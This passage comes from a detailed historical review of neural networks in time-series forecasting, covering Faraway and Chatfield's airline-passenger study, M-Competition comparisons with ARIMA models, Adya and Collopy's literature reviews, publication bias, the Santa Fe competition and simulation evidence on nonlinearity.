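The first attempts failed for numerical reasons. By default, the software applied the logistic function at the output, which kept every forecast between 0 and 1, although the data went up to 622. Switching to a linear output was not enough, because the random starting weights were out of proportion to the data. If a hidden unit receives an input of 400 through a weight of 0.5, its sum is 200, far out on the flat part of the logistic curve. The derivative for that weight contains the factor z·(1 − z), which is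 then practically zero and gives the search almost no direction. Dividing the data by 100 fixed this, but dividing by 1,000 caused convergence problems again. Faraway and Chatfield could offer no better rule for choosing the scale than trial and error.

Local minima were harder to deal with. The network with inputs at lags 1 and 12 and two hidden units has only nine weights, yet restarting the search from different random weights led to seven different minima. Their squared errors on the past data ranged from 2.30 to 2.51, a difference of 9%, while their multi-step scores for 1960 ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, a difference of a third. The minimum with the best fit did not give the best forecasts. Two people using the same data, network and software could therefore publish noticeably different results. From then on Faraway and Chatfield fitted every network at least 50 times and kept the fit with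 the lowest error on the past data, although even this did not guarantee the best set of weights.

The weights varied far more than the forecasts. At one minimum the two hidden units had output weights of −0.14 and 16.10, so the second unit contributed almost all of the hidden layer's effect. At another the output weights were 6.73 and 5.32, and the units contributed about equally. When Faraway later re-ran the nine-weight network in R, the successor to S-PLUS, the output weights changed from −15.60 and 31.27 to 49.62 and −28.34. The fit was nearly identical, and by Faraway and Chatfield's figures no monthly forecast for 1960 changed by more than about 4,000 passengers. An analyst can thus use such a network to forecast but learns little about the series from its weights, whereas each of the airline model's two coefficients has a clear meaning.

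Liang (2005), in *Bayesian neural networks for nonlinear time series forecasting*, later sampled many sets of weights in proportion to their probability given the data. He averaged their forecasts, so he did not have to pick one minimum.

### Choosing the lags

Most of the differences in accuracy came from the choice of lags and the number of hidden units. The table shows some of the models Faraway and Chatfield compared. "Past error" is the sum of squared one-step errors on the data used for fitting. Lower values are better in every column after the second.

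| Model | Coefficients | Past error | AIC | BIC | Multi-step error, 1960 | One-step error, 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-Jenkins airline model | 2 | 1.08 | −556 | −546 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Linear regression, lags 1, 12, 13 | 4 | 1.18 | −541 | −526 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Network, lags 1, 12, 13, one unit | 6 | 1.18 | −537 | −514 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Network, lags 1, 12, two units | 9 | 2.30 | −456 | −422 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
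| Network, lags 1 to 4, two units | 13 | 7.74 | −333 | −283 | 58.52 | 1.03 |
| Network, lags 1, 2, 12, four units | 21 | 1.91 | −455 | −375 | 6.82 | 1.03 |
| Network, lags 1 to 13, four units | 61 | 0.26 | −605 | −375 | 4.12 | 1.12 |

A beginner might well choose lags 1 to 4, the most recent months. That network has no input from the same month a year earlier, and its multi-step forecasts were off by about 220,000 passengers in a typical month. A slightly more experienced user might include every lag up to 13. With four hidden units, this network has 61 weights, about one for every two months of data. It fits the past data far better than any other model in the table, but its multi-step error is more than ten times that of the airline model.

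The successful networks used lags 1 and 12, with or without 13. These are the lags in the airline model's formula, so knowledge of Box-Jenkins models had helped to design the networks. Faraway and Chatfield asked whether someone without this knowledge could have found them. In a network with all 13 lags and two hidden units, the unit with the most influence on the forecast had weights of 0.26, 0.21 and −0.20 on lags 1, 12 and 13, and none larger than 0.09 in size on the others. The weights indicated the right lags for this series but not for the 1973 sales series, which is unsurprising because weights can change so much from one run to the next. Faraway and Chatfield knew of no general way to choose the lags except from the context and from other models of similar data.

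This weakened one argument for neural networks. A 1993 article by Hoptroff had suggested that people who knew little about forecasting or networks could quickly prepare reasonable forecasts, because a computer could do everything. On the airline series, such people could easily have ended up with a network that used lags 1 to 4 as inputs.

### AIC against BIC

Adding hidden units could also make the forecasts much worse. With lags 1, 2 and 12, going from two units to four reduced the error on past data from 2.17 to 1.91 but raised the multi-step forecast error from 0.34 to 6.82. Faraway and Chatfield's plots of the two networks' predictions showed that the larger network followed the middle range of the data more closely but predicted too low at high values. This is especially harmful for a growing series, because the next forecast usually lies near the top of the range.

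A forecaster needs some way to reject such a network before the outcomes are known. The AIC did not provide one, because it gave its best score among the networks to the one with 61 weights. The BIC chose the network with six. Both measures start from the same fit term, n·ln(S/n), where n is 119, the 132 months less the 13 needed as first inputs. The fit term is about −727 for the large network and −549 for the small one, an advantage of 178 points for the large network. The penalties then decide the matter:

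AIC: 2 × 61 = 122 against 2 × 6 = 12, a difference of 110

BIC: 61 + 61·ln(119) = 353 against 6 + 6·ln(119) = 35, a difference of 318.

The large network keeps a lead of 68 points on the AIC and trails by about 140 on the BIC. Faraway and Chatfield therefore recommended the BIC. They also considered a corrected version of the AIC, which adds

2(k + 1)(k + 2) / (n − k − 2)

for a model with k coefficients. The correction is only 1 point for the six-weight network but 140 for the one with 61 weights, and the corrected measure chose a network with 11 weights. That network forecast as well as the BIC's choice.

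Choosing a network by its BIC helped avoid very bad forecasts but did not identify the best one. The network on lags 1 and 12 had a far worse BIC than the one that also used lag 13, because its error on past data was twice as large. Yet the network without lag 13 had the better one-step score, 0.34 against 0.50, and beat Box-Jenkins more clearly than any other network in the table. A forecaster following the BIC would not have chosen it, and its lead was visible only after the outcomes for 1960 were known. The network chosen by BIC beat the airline model on multi-step forecasts, 0.33 to 0.39, but lost on one-step forecasts, 0.50 to 0.43. The airline model had a better BIC than any of these networks.

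These differences are also small compared with the effect of a single month. In July 1960 the airlines carried 622,000 passengers, the highest total in the series, and the nine-weight network's multi-step forecast was 589,000. The squared error for that month is 0.11, almost a third of the network's total. A slightly less busy July could have changed the order of the leading models, but it could not have made the network with 61 weights competitive.

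Even the better models forecast less accurately than their fit suggested. The airline model's typical one-step error was about 9,500 passengers on the past data and 19,000 in 1960. For the 61-weight network, the figures were about 6,700 and 31,000. In his career retrospective, *Confessions of a pragmatic statistician*, Chatfield (2002) wrote that out-of-sample accuracy is typically twice as bad as the fit suggests, and gave this as his reason for preferring simple models. The airline model matches his rule almost exactly, so the loss of accuracy is not peculiar to networks, although the network's extra weights made it much larger.

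### Networks on prepared data

Faraway and Chatfield also took logarithms of the data, as a statistician would, before fitting a network. With lags 1, 12 and 13 and two hidden units, the errors were 0.44 and 0.63, slightly worse than for the same network on the raw data. Logarithms had helped the Box-Jenkins model considerably but did not help the network. This may be because a forecast depends mainly on the value a year earlier, which no month exceeded by more than about 40%, and the logarithm is nearly a straight line over so short a range.

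A second network used lags 1 to 4 of the logged series, after removal of a linear trend and the monthly averages. Its errors were 0.66 and 0.56. Its BIC was very good, at −550, if only its 13 weights were counted. But the trend and monthly averages were also estimated from the data, and adding 14 coefficients for them worsened the BIC to −468. The BIC formula does not specify how to count such preparation, so an analyst can make a model that uses it look better or worse by choosing what to count.

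A third network was closest to the Box-Jenkins procedure. Its inputs were lags 1 to 4 of the series after taking logarithms, ordinary differences and seasonal differences. Its multi-step error was 4.35, compared with 2.16 from assuming, without a model, that the differenced logarithms would be zero. The network had fitted patterns in the differenced data that did not continue.

### Why the networks were nearly linear

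Neural networks are appealing because they can fit curves, so Faraway and Chatfield plotted the functions their networks had fitted. With lags 1 and 12 as the only inputs, the forecast is a surface over a plane. The surface was curved overall but close to flat near the diagonal of the plane, where most of the data lie because the totals for the previous month and the same month a year earlier rise together. A plot for a network with four lags showed much the same.

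This can happen because the middle of the logistic curve is almost straight. Between inputs of −1 and 1, the curve rises from 0.27 to 0.73, while a straight line through its centre with the same slope would rise from 0.25 to 0.75. If the weighted sums in the important hidden units stay within roughly this range, the network behaves like a linear formula, even though it could produce curves outside it.

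Two other statistical methods also suggested that the airline series is close to linear. A generalized additive model estimates a separate curve for each lag and adds the curves up. The curve for lag 2 was indistinguishable from zero, and those for lags 1, 12 and 13 were almost straight. Projection pursuit regression forms weighted sums of the lags and applies an estimated curve to each. One sum was enough, and its curve was practically straight. The additive model can detect nonlinearity. On the sunspot series, which nearly everyone regards as nonlinear, it produced two straight pieces with a bend between them.

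Faraway and Chatfield therefore fitted an ordinary linear regression to the raw data:

F(t) = 0.0322 + 0.7824·x(t−1) + 1.0720·x(t−12) − 0.8394·x(t−13).

The regression's multi-step error was 0.32, against 0.39 for the airline model and 0.33 for the best network, and its BIC was better than that of any network on the raw data. It did worse than the airline model on one-step forecasts, with an error of 0.51 against 0.43.

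The coefficients explain how a linear formula can handle seasonal swings that grow with the series. The last one is almost exactly the product of the two before it, since 0.7824 × 1.0720 = 0.8387. The equation is therefore nearly the same as

F(t) = 0.03 + 1.072·x(t−12) + 0.78·[x(t−1) − 1.072·x(t−13)].

The forecast takes the figure for the same month last year and raises it by 7.2% for growth. It then adds 78% of the amount by which last month's figure exceeded its own year-earlier figure raised by 7.2%, or subtracts 78% of any shortfall. Growth by a fixed percentage multiplies both the level and the seasonal swing by a constant, which is a linear operation. A linear model can therefore reproduce the growing seasonal swing that had made the series look like a good case for a neural network.

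This limits what the airline series can show about networks. A network's flexibility can improve its forecasts only if the relation between past and future values is nonlinear over the range of the data. In this series the relation was nearly linear, so the comparison mainly measured how much unneeded flexibility worsens a network's forecasts.

### A longer test

To check that the results did not depend on forecasting from a December, Faraway and Chatfield refitted the models to the first 126 months and forecast the last 18. The airline model scored 0.61 on multi-step forecasts and 0.47 on one-step forecasts, and beat all nine networks on both.

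| Model | Multi-step error, 18 months | One-step error, 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Box-Jenkins airline model | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Network, lags 1, 12, two units | 1.33 | 0.99 |
| Network, lags 1, 12, 13, one unit | 2.59 | 0.66 |
| Network, lags 1, 12, 13, two units | 2.05 | 0.60 |
| Network, lags 1, 2, 12, 13, two units | 18.10 | 1.48 |

The sums now cover 18 errors instead of 12. The airline model's multi-step error per month hardly changed, while the error of the six-weight network, which again had the best BIC, became about five times as large. The network that used lags 1 and 12 lost the lead in one-step forecasting that it had held in the shorter test. The networks' apparent successes in forecasting 1960 had depended on the month in which the test started.

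Part of the deterioration comes from forecasting more than a year ahead, when a network must use its own forecasts for lag 12 as well as lag 1, but the airline model has to do this too. The networks' forecasts may also deteriorate because they lack the moving-average terms that the airline model uses to discount an unusual month just before the forecast begins. Too many weights cannot be the whole explanation, since a network with only six did badly. A linear regression on the same 126 months would have helped to separate these causes, but Faraway and Chatfield did not report one.

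### The dispute with the computer scientists

The results gave Faraway and Chatfield little reason to trust the success that Tang and colleagues had reported on the same series. They complained mainly that the 1991 paper did not explain how its networks were fitted. Readers had to guess, for example, that Tang and colleagues had divided the data by 1,000 so that a logistic output could produce the forecasts. The stated numbers of hidden units suggest that some of the networks had more weights than the series had observations. Without the details, no one could tell whether the difference between the two studies came from the networks, the fitting or the choice of which results to report.

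They expected computer scientists to object that the networks in the study were too simple. The networks had no extra hidden layers, feedback connections or skip-layer connections, which run directly from the inputs to the output. They answered that more versatile networks can go wrong in more ways, and that the analyst already had more than enough choices to make with a series this short.

The answer is convincing for extra layers, which would have added weights to models that already had too many. It is weaker for skip-layer connections, which add the linear regression that the network needed on this series. Faraway and Chatfield also mentioned regularization, which penalises large weights, but did not use it. It might have reduced overfitting in the 61-weight network, which they had fitted to past data as closely as 50 searches allowed. Their results therefore count against large networks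 fitted without regularization more than against networks in general.

The two statisticians also had an objection that better fitting would not remove. A firm that plans its stock needs a range of likely outcomes as well as a single forecast. An analyst can calculate this range from an ARIMA model because the model includes a description of its random errors. The networks had no such description, and the statisticians saw no obvious way to calculate a range from them.

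Besides the airline data, Faraway and Chatfield had analysed one other series, the 1973 sales data, where the networks were even less persuasive, perhaps partly because the series was shorter still. They wrote that two series give little insight into the general forecasting ability of networks. A case study can show how much depends on the analyst's skill and on the fitting routine, but finding out which kinds of data suit a network requires a competition on many series.

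## Tests on hundreds of business series and the first review, 1992 to 1998

When Faraway and Chatfield called for a competition on many series, two research teams had already run neural networks on large parts of the M-Competition data and reached opposite conclusions.

### A network that lost and a network that won

Foster, Collopy and Ungar (1992), in *Neural Network Forecasting of Short, Noisy Time Series*, used all 181 yearly and 203 quarterly series and left out the monthly ones. According to Adya and Collopy (1995), in *Does AI Research Aid Prediction?*, the study used networks in two ways. The network that forecast the series directly produced significantly worse forecasts than linear regression and a simple average of several methods.

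The other network combined forecasts from existing methods, weighting each method according to the features of the series. It significantly outperformed both regression and the simple average.

The simple average was a demanding rival. Suppose two methods have no systematic bias, their errors have the same variance σ², and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The error of their average then has variance

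σ²·(1 + ρ)/2.

With ρ = 0.6 this is 0.8σ², so averaging lowers the expected squared error by a fifth, and the forecaster does not have to know which method is better. To improve on the average, the forecaster needs to know when to trust which method:

F = w·F1 + (1 − w)·F2.

If F1 extends the trend and F2 is a flat line, a high w suits a steadily growing series and a low w suits an erratic one. A short series contains little evidence about its own best w, but several hundred series contain a good deal about which method suits which kind of data, and the combining network could draw on that evidence. If Foster and his co-authors fitted the direct network to each series alone, it had very little data to learn from, with only nine values in the shortest series.

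Adya and Collopy also report that the networks became more conservative, as a human expert might, when the horizon lengthened or the data became noisier. This was sensible, but the direct forecasts still performed poorly.

### Networks against the competition's experts

A 1994 review by Hill, Marquez, O'Connor and Remus, *Artificial neural network models for forecasting and decision making*, found networks comparable overall with statistical models. Three of them, Hill, O'Connor and Remus, then obtained a result much more favourable to networks in *Neural Network Models for Time Series Forecasts* (1996). They compared networks with six sets of forecasts from the M-Competition, produced by experts in each method. Zhao lists the six as Box-Jenkins, single exponential smoothing and Holt's smoothing on deseasonalised data, a naive forecast, a graphical method that relied on human judgement, and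 a combination of six methods. This was a much harder test than Sharda and Patil's, which had compared networks with ARIMA alone.

The networks had significantly lower absolute percentage errors than the traditional methods on monthly and quarterly series, and about the same errors on yearly series. Hill and colleagues found the networks particularly effective on discontinuous series, where the level or pattern changes abruptly.

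A linear model has trouble with such data. For example, if a series that has stood at 100 jumps to 150 and stays there, an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with θ = 0.8 treats most of the jump as temporary, so its next three one-step forecasts are 110, 118 and 124. In a neural network, the output of a hidden unit with large weights switches from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as the input crosses a threshold, so the network can follow one rule at low values and another at high ones. It can learn the second rule only if the training data include some high values, and it cannot predict the first jump.

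Later writers disagree on whether Hill and colleagues used 104 series or 111. Zhao, who tried to reproduce the study, gives 111. That is also the size of the sample that the Box-Jenkins analysts forecast in 1982, and the International Institute of Forecasters still distributes it as a separate file on its data page, IIF's *M-Competition*. The sample has 20 yearly, 23 quarterly and 68 monthly series. With 6, 8 and 18 forecasts per series, the total is

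20 × 6 + 23 × 8 + 68 × 18 = 1,528 forecasts.

Zhao counts 1,451 forecasts in the comparison, 77 fewer than the full sample's 1,528. So 111 is the right number of series for the sample, but Hill and colleagues cannot have scored every forecast in it. Leaving out seven series would produce a gap of about this size and may be where the figure 104 comes from. Omitting whole series cannot explain the entire gap, though, because each complete series contributes an even number of forecasts and 77 is odd.

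### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the conflict disappears once the series are sorted by type. The numbers for Hill and colleagues are those of the full sample.

| Type of data | Foster and co-authors, direct network | Hill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 181 series, network worse on yearly and quarterly data | 20 series, about equal |
| Quarterly | 203 series, included in the result above | 23 series, network better |
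| Monthly | Not tested | 68 series, network better |

Neither team found that neural networks beat the alternatives on yearly data. Only Hill and colleagues tested monthly series, which make up 80% of the forecasts in the full sample and are usually the longest. The teams' results directly contradict each other on quarterly data, where one team had 203 series and the other 23. Those 23 series supply 184 forecasts, but the errors within a series tend to be correlated, because a forecaster who misjudges the trend will usually miss all eight quarters in the same direction. A significance test that treats these eight errors as independent makes a lead look more certain than it is.

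How the networks were fitted may explain more of the difference. Zhao, Collopy and Kennedy (2008), in *The Problem of Neural Networks in Business Forecasting*, tried to reproduce the 1996 results. They found the same pattern across types of data, and their results supported using networks on nonlinear and discontinuous series, but their gains were not nearly as large. They traced this shortfall to the stopping rules, which determine when training ends.

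Stopping training early keeps the weights from fitting noise, so the stopping rule largely determines how flexible the final network is. Zhao and colleagues found that the 1996 stopping rules gave extremely variable results, and that Hill and colleagues had not described them well enough for others to reproduce the networks. A firm that adopted the method would have had the same difficulty and would not have known why its forecasts fell short of the published ones.

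Another difference is that the experts of 1982 submitted their forecasts without seeing the outcomes, which had been public for more than a decade when Hill and colleagues made theirs. Hill and colleagues followed the competition's ground rules, but they could have picked the stopping rule by its test error, as Patil picked the number of hidden units. There is no evidence that they did, and Foster and his co-authors also worked with published outcomes, yet their direct network lost. The possibility is still a reason to give more weight to the smaller gains in the replication.

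The monthly result is the best evidence from these years that a network could beat good statistical methods on business data, although probably by less than Hill and colleagues reported. The evidence on quarterly data conflicts.

### Company earnings, electricity and farm prices

In *Neural network forecasting of quarterly accounting earnings*, Callen, Kwan and colleagues (1996) forecast the quarterly earnings of 296 companies on the New York Stock Exchange, with at most 89 quarters (about 22 years) of data for each. They compared a neural network with three small linear models that accounting researchers had developed for such series. The network's errors were significantly larger than those of the Brown-Rozeff and Griffin-Watts models and significantly smaller than those of the Foster model, which is unrelated to the Foster of the 1992 study.

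The three rivals are all seasonal ARIMA models. Griffin-Watts is the airline model with a season of four quarters instead of twelve months. The other two, apart from a constant, are

Foster: F(t) = x(t−4) + φ·[x(t−1) − x(t−5)]

Brown-Rozeff: F(t) = x(t−4) + φ·[x(t−1) − x(t−5)] − Θ·e(t−4).

The Foster and Brown-Rozeff models both start from the same quarter a year earlier and add part of the latest year-on-year change. The Brown-Rozeff model also corrects for part of its forecast error from a year earlier. Suppose a company closed a factory last spring and its earnings came in 50 below the forecast. The Foster model carries the whole shortfall into this spring's forecast. With Θ = 0.6, the Brown-Rozeff model adds back 60% of it, or 30, because it treats most of the shortfall as a one-time event.

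Both of the models that beat the network have a seasonal moving-average term, and the one that lost to it does not. An ordinary network also lacks this term, and having only 89 observations makes it hard to estimate the many lags needed to imitate it. This may be why the network ranked third, behind the two models with the term and ahead of the one without. If so, the result depends less on whether earnings are nonlinear than on how each method treats one-off events. Callen and colleagues concluded more broadly that the performance of networks depends on the context, and stressed that a network need not beat linear models even when the data are financial, seasonal and nonlinear.

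Researchers in other fields found results more favourable to networks, though usually on far fewer series. Electric utilities need to forecast demand, or load, a few hours or days ahead, and they have long, frequent records. According to Adya and Collopy, Chen, Yu and Moghaddamjo (1992) found that a network predicted load better than ARIMA models and adapted better to changes. Their title describes the method as weather-sensitive. Weather strongly affects the use of heating and air conditioning, so if the ARIMA models used only past load, part of the network's lead came from its additional data.

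Zhao cites a 1996 comparison by Kohzadi and co-authors on monthly US prices of live cattle and wheat. The networks were considerably more accurate than ARIMA models and identified more of the turning points. However, Caire and co-authors found in 1992 that a network only matched ARIMA on daily data. Each study used only one or two series, so it is impossible to tell whether the results reflect the merits of the method or the peculiarities of the data.

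### Forty-eight studies and three tests of fairness

By the mid-1990s, enough studies had been published for Adya and Collopy to ask how many could support any conclusion. Their 1998 review in the *Journal of Forecasting*, *How Effective are Neural Networks at Forecasting and Prediction?*, covered 48 studies of business forecasting and prediction. To count as well validated, a study had to compare the network with a well-accepted method, test it out-of-sample, and use a reasonable number of forecasts, which the 1995 version of the review had set at more than forty.

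To pass three further tests, the researchers had to show that the network had learned the training data, worked on new data, and gave stable results across different samples.

Of the 48 studies, 27 were well validated, and 11 of these also met the criteria for implementation. Adya and Collopy counted those 11 as informative, along with another 11 in which the network did well despite flaws in its implementation. They concluded that 18 of these 22 studies supported the use of networks.

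Their table does not quite agree with this total.

| Well-validated studies | Network better | Network worse or results mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound implementation | 8 | 3 |
| Flawed implementation | 11 | 5 |

The favourable studies add up to 19. The discrepancy cannot come from the second row, since only its 11 favourable studies counted as informative, so either 7 or 8 of the 11 soundest studies must have favoured networks. The discrepancy is small, but the conclusion rests on few studies.

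The exclusion of the five studies at the bottom right had a larger effect. Adya and Collopy reasoned that a badly built network that wins would presumably win by more if it were built properly, whereas one that loses may have lost because of its flaws. In the 1995 version they noted that some of the losing studies had kept the learning rate fixed, so training could have stopped at a poor local minimum. Their argument is fair if the question is whether networks have potential, but excluding these studies makes the tally useless as an estimate of how often networks win.

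If there were 20 sound and 20 flawed studies, and the network won exactly half of each, the rule would keep all the sound studies but only the 10 flawed ones that the network won. The network would then have won 20 of the 30 remaining studies, or 67%, even though it won only half of the original 40. In the actual review, the network did better in 19 of the 22 informative studies, or 86%, and in 19 of all 27 well-validated studies, or 70%.

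The result also depended on the tests of implementation. In 1995, Adya and Collopy asked whether the researchers tried alternative network designs, varied the learning rate and momentum, and had enough training examples. Only 5 of 51 network studies passed both sets of tests that year, compared with 11 of 48 in 1998. One of the five was the 1991 paper by Tang and colleagues, which reported that networks beat Box-Jenkins at 12 and 24 months ahead and tied at 1 and 6 months. Faraway and Chatfield could not reproduce that paper's airline results. Another compared a new type of network only with other learning algorithms and included no traditional method, although comparison with a well-accepted model was one of the requirements.

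### What counted as a success for networks

Most of the studies had little to do with the choice between networks and ARIMA models. Only three of the eleven soundest studies in the 1998 review dealt with time-series forecasting. Much of the literature concerned classification, such as predicting from a company's accounts whether it will go bankrupt. Those studies usually compared networks with regression or discriminant analysis, a statistical method for sorting cases into groups. Doing well at classification does not show that a network can forecast sales accurately.

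The 1995 version describes the individual studies and counts 16 well-validated ones as favourable to networks. By Adya and Collopy's descriptions, only two of the 16 report that a network forecast a series better than a Box-Jenkins or other ARIMA model: the paper by Tang and colleagues and the one on electricity load. In a third, by Lee and Jhee, the network helped the Box-Jenkins analyst identify the right model from the same linear family.

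The study by Foster and his co-authors is also among the 16. It is included because of its combining network, although its direct network lost significantly. The tally had one entry per study, so it could record only one of these results. A reader who took the total as a measure of direct forecasting would have counted one of the largest losses of the period as a win.

### Publication bias

A tally of published studies can also be skewed by publication bias, which arises when researchers submit, or journals accept, favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones. Chatfield suspected this bias in this literature. Testing the quality of the studies cannot remove it, and its effect can be large even if every published study is honest and competent.

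Suppose that networks and ARIMA models are equally accurate, and that 40 teams each compare them on ten series. By chance, the network will win on at least seven series in about 17% of the comparisons, or roughly seven of the 40. If only those seven teams publish, readers will find seven independent studies that all favour networks. The published wins will also be too large, because a team that repeats one of these studies on fresh data should expect the network to win on only about five of ten series.

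Zhao and colleagues' replication found smaller gains, as publication bias would lead one to expect. This does not prove bias, since the poorly described stopping rules could have had the same effect, and the replication did find the same pattern across types of data. In finance, Qi had used networks to predict returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Qi reported that an investor who switched holdings on the network's forecasts would have ended up richer, and at lower risk, than one who relied on linear regression. Racine tried to replicate these results in *On the Nonlinear Predictability of Stock Returns Using Financial and Economic Variables* and could not.

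The 1995 review also contains weak evidence of selective publication. Of the 17 studies that compared a network with another method but failed the review's validation tests, 13 (76%) favoured the network, compared with 59% of the 27 well-validated studies. With so few studies, the gap could be due to chance, and lenient testing could explain it as easily as selective publication.

Journals did publish results unfavourable to neural networks, including the study in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in which networks did worse on company earnings, and Faraway and Chatfield's paper in *Applied Statistics*. Both appeared after the initial enthusiasm for networks, when a failure had become interesting in its own right. Nobody knows how many earlier failures went unreported, so the share of published wins cannot be used to estimate the probability that a network will forecast the next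 series better.

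## Whether nonlinear data favour the network, 1991 to 2005

The best argument for neural networks is that they can fit curves of almost any shape, so they ought to forecast nonlinear series better than ARIMA models, which are linear. In an ARIMA model, doubling the distance of last month's sales from their average doubles the effect on the forecast, whatever the state of the market. Many real processes are nonlinear. Allende and colleagues mention economic series that behave one way when the economy enters a recession and another way when it recovers. Between 1991 and 2005, researchers tested the argument on physical measurements, simulated data and hundreds of economic series.

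### The universal approximation theorem

In the late 1980s several groups of mathematicians proved that a feed-forward network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. Take a continuous function g of the lags, a closed and bounded region of possible inputs, and a tolerance ε, however small. Then some number of hidden units and some set of weights give

|network − g| < ε

everywhere in the region. Wan (1994), in *Time Series Prediction by Using a Connectionist Network with Internal Delay Lines*, combined this with a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. For a wide class of deterministic systems, a long enough run of past values fixes the state of the system and therefore the next value. An exact rule for forecasting then exists, and some network comes as close to it as anyone likes.

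The theorem leaves most of a forecaster's difficulties unsolved. It guarantees that good weights exist, but a search may not find them. Faraway and Chatfield, for example, found seven minima for one small network. The network may also need a very large number of hidden units. The guarantee holds only inside the region, and a growing series keeps moving beyond its past range. Drossu and Obradovic (1996) point out that older tools such as Taylor and Fourier series are also universal approximators.

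Noise and short records are a further problem. Let g now stand for the average next value given the past. Wan splits the expected squared error of a network's forecast N into two parts:

E[(x − N)²] = E[(x − g)²] + E[(N − g)²].

The first part is noise, which no method can remove. The theorem concerns the second part, and promises that the right weights make it small. But the forecaster has to estimate the weights from n noisy observations. For least-squares fitting with k coefficients, a standard approximation for the extra squared error is

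σ²·k/n,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With 100 observations, a linear model with 3 coefficients loses about 3% of the noise variance in this way and a network with 13 weights loses about 13%. The network will forecast better only if the curvature that the linear model misses is worth more than the difference, 10%. The approximation is rough for networks, because different sets of weights can give nearly the same forecasts. It does show why physicists and business forecasters could have such different experiences: if the noise is close to zero, so is the cost of extra weights.

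A supporter of networks might reply that a network can always approximate the linear model, and Drossu and Obradovic showed how. Each lag gets its own hidden unit with a small input weight β. When βx is near zero, the unit's output is about 1/2 + βx/4, so an output weight of 4φ/β reproduces the autoregressive term φx, apart from a constant. For inputs between −1 and 1 and β = 0.5, the error is at most 2%.

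They tried this on the sizes of 2,000 successive frames of compressed video, fitting models to the first half and testing them on the second. The best linear model was an autoregression on six lags. A network with six inputs and six hidden units forecast only slightly better, and adding inputs, units or layers did not improve its forecasts significantly. They also used the second half to choose the models, so the slight gain is not strictly an out-of-sample result.

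### The Santa Fe competition

Networks had their most favourable conditions in a competition run through the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. The organisers, Gershenfeld and Weigend (1993), wanted to compare neural networks and other new techniques with mature ones on the same data, because the new techniques had given unreliable results. They supplied six data sets, including the intensity of a laser, exchange rates recorded trade by trade, the brightness of a variable star and an unfinished fugue by Bach. Each set had 1,000 to 100,000 values, whereas most M-Competition series had fewer than 100.

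The laser's intensity swings up and down in slowly growing oscillations, then suddenly collapses and starts again. Contestants received 1,000 values and had to forecast the next 100 without seeing any of them. Wan, an engineer at Stanford, won with a network in which every connection carries a weighted sum of several recent signals instead of one. It had two hidden layers of 12 units, with 25 weights on each connection in the first stage and 5 on each in the later two. Adding a constant for each unit gives

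(12 × 25 + 12) + (144 × 5 + 12) + (12 × 5 + 1) = 1,105 weights,

more than the number of observations. "A statistician would probably have a heart attack over this," Wan wrote.

Wan's winning entry had a mean squared error of 0.027 times the variance of the series, so its typical error was about a sixth of the standard deviation. Forecasting the average would have given an error equal to the variance. The network also located the next collapse, which a linear model can hardly do because its multi-step forecasts are sums of waves that grow or fade smoothly. For contrast, Wan plotted a linear autoregression on 25 lags.

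Wan's judgement also contributed to the win. He saw that the network's forecasts deteriorated after about 75 steps, so he replaced the last 25 with a similar stretch from the known data. Without this change the error would have been 0.055. The 1,000 known values contained only two collapses, and the 100 he had set aside for checking contained none. He therefore also chose between networks by how well they reproduced a collapse in the training data. After the competition he started the same network from four other points in the series. The errors ranged from 0.023 to 0.487, so the official test had started from one of the easier points.

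The result is still impressive, and such a large network could succeed because the data had little noise. Its one-step error on the training data was less than a thousandth of the variance. Wan found that smaller networks, or a penalty on large weights, gave steadier long-range forecasts but failed to predict the collapse.

On the exchange rates, however, a network that fitted the training data did no better out-of-sample than a random walk (the naive forecast), according to Faraway and Chatfield. Wan did not try his network on that series. He briefly attempted the competition's computer-generated series, which was chaotic and had 100,000 values, but the first results were not encouraging. A large amount of nonlinear data did not guarantee success. Gershenfeld and Weigend reported that simple "black-box" approaches had generally failed. Every successful entrant had explored the data before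 applying an algorithm.

### Sunspots and the choice of a linear rival

Sunspot numbers, another popular test, follow a cycle of about 11 years and rise faster than they fall. A linear model with normally distributed errors cannot reproduce this asymmetry, because the series it generates have the same statistical properties forwards and backwards in time.

The danger lies in what the network has to beat. A second-order autoregression, or AR(2), the rival that Park and his co-authors chose, can produce a cycle of the right length. For example,

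x(t) = 1.4·x(t−1) − 0.7·x(t−2) + e(t)

has a cycle of about 10.8 years. But the swing in its forecasts shrinks to about 15% of its size within one cycle, because the model looks back only two years. A network with ten or more lags has nearly the whole previous cycle to draw on. If it wins, the reason may be the additional lags, which a linear model could use just as well. A subset AR(9), an autoregression that keeps lags 1, 2 and 9 and drops those between, needs only one more coefficient than the AR(2) and is a much fairer rival.

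Beating the subset model would be evidence that curvature matters, though not that the forecaster needs a network. Faraway and Chatfield took the bend that their additive model had found in the sunspots as a sign that a threshold model might suit the series better than a network. In its simplest form, such a model has two autoregressions and switches between them:

F(t) = a1 + b1·x(t−1) if x(t−1) is below c

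F(t) = a2 + b2·x(t−1) otherwise.

This model has five coefficients, including the threshold c, and the analyst can see from them how the series behaves on either side of the threshold. Beating an AR(2) is the easiest of three tests for a network.

### Series with a known rule

In a simulation, researchers generate the series themselves and know the best possible forecast, so they avoid the argument about rival models. Faraway and Chatfield cite two simulation studies. Kuan and White (1994) found that networks could handle nonlinear data successfully, and Stern (1996) found that linear models forecast linear data better than networks did.

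A simple threshold process gives an idea of the amounts at stake:

x(t) = −0.8·|x(t−1)| + e(t),

where e(t) is normal with variance 1. The slope is 0.8 when the last value was negative and −0.8 when it was positive, so the relation reverses completely. About four-fifths of the values are negative, however, and a straight line with a slope of 0.52 fits tolerably well. A forecaster who knows the rule has a mean squared error of 1. The straight line's error works out at 1.20, which makes its typical error only 9% larger.

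The next table adds the error from estimating each model's parameters on 100 observations, approximated as σ²·k/n. Both models use one lag. The linear model has two coefficients, and the network has two hidden units and seven weights. The calculation assumes that the network can reproduce the bend closely.

| True process | Squared error, linear model | Squared error, network | Typical error, network ÷ linear |
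|---|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Threshold process, slopes 0.4 and −0.4 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| Threshold process, slopes 0.8 and −0.8 | 1.22 | 1.07 | 0.94 |

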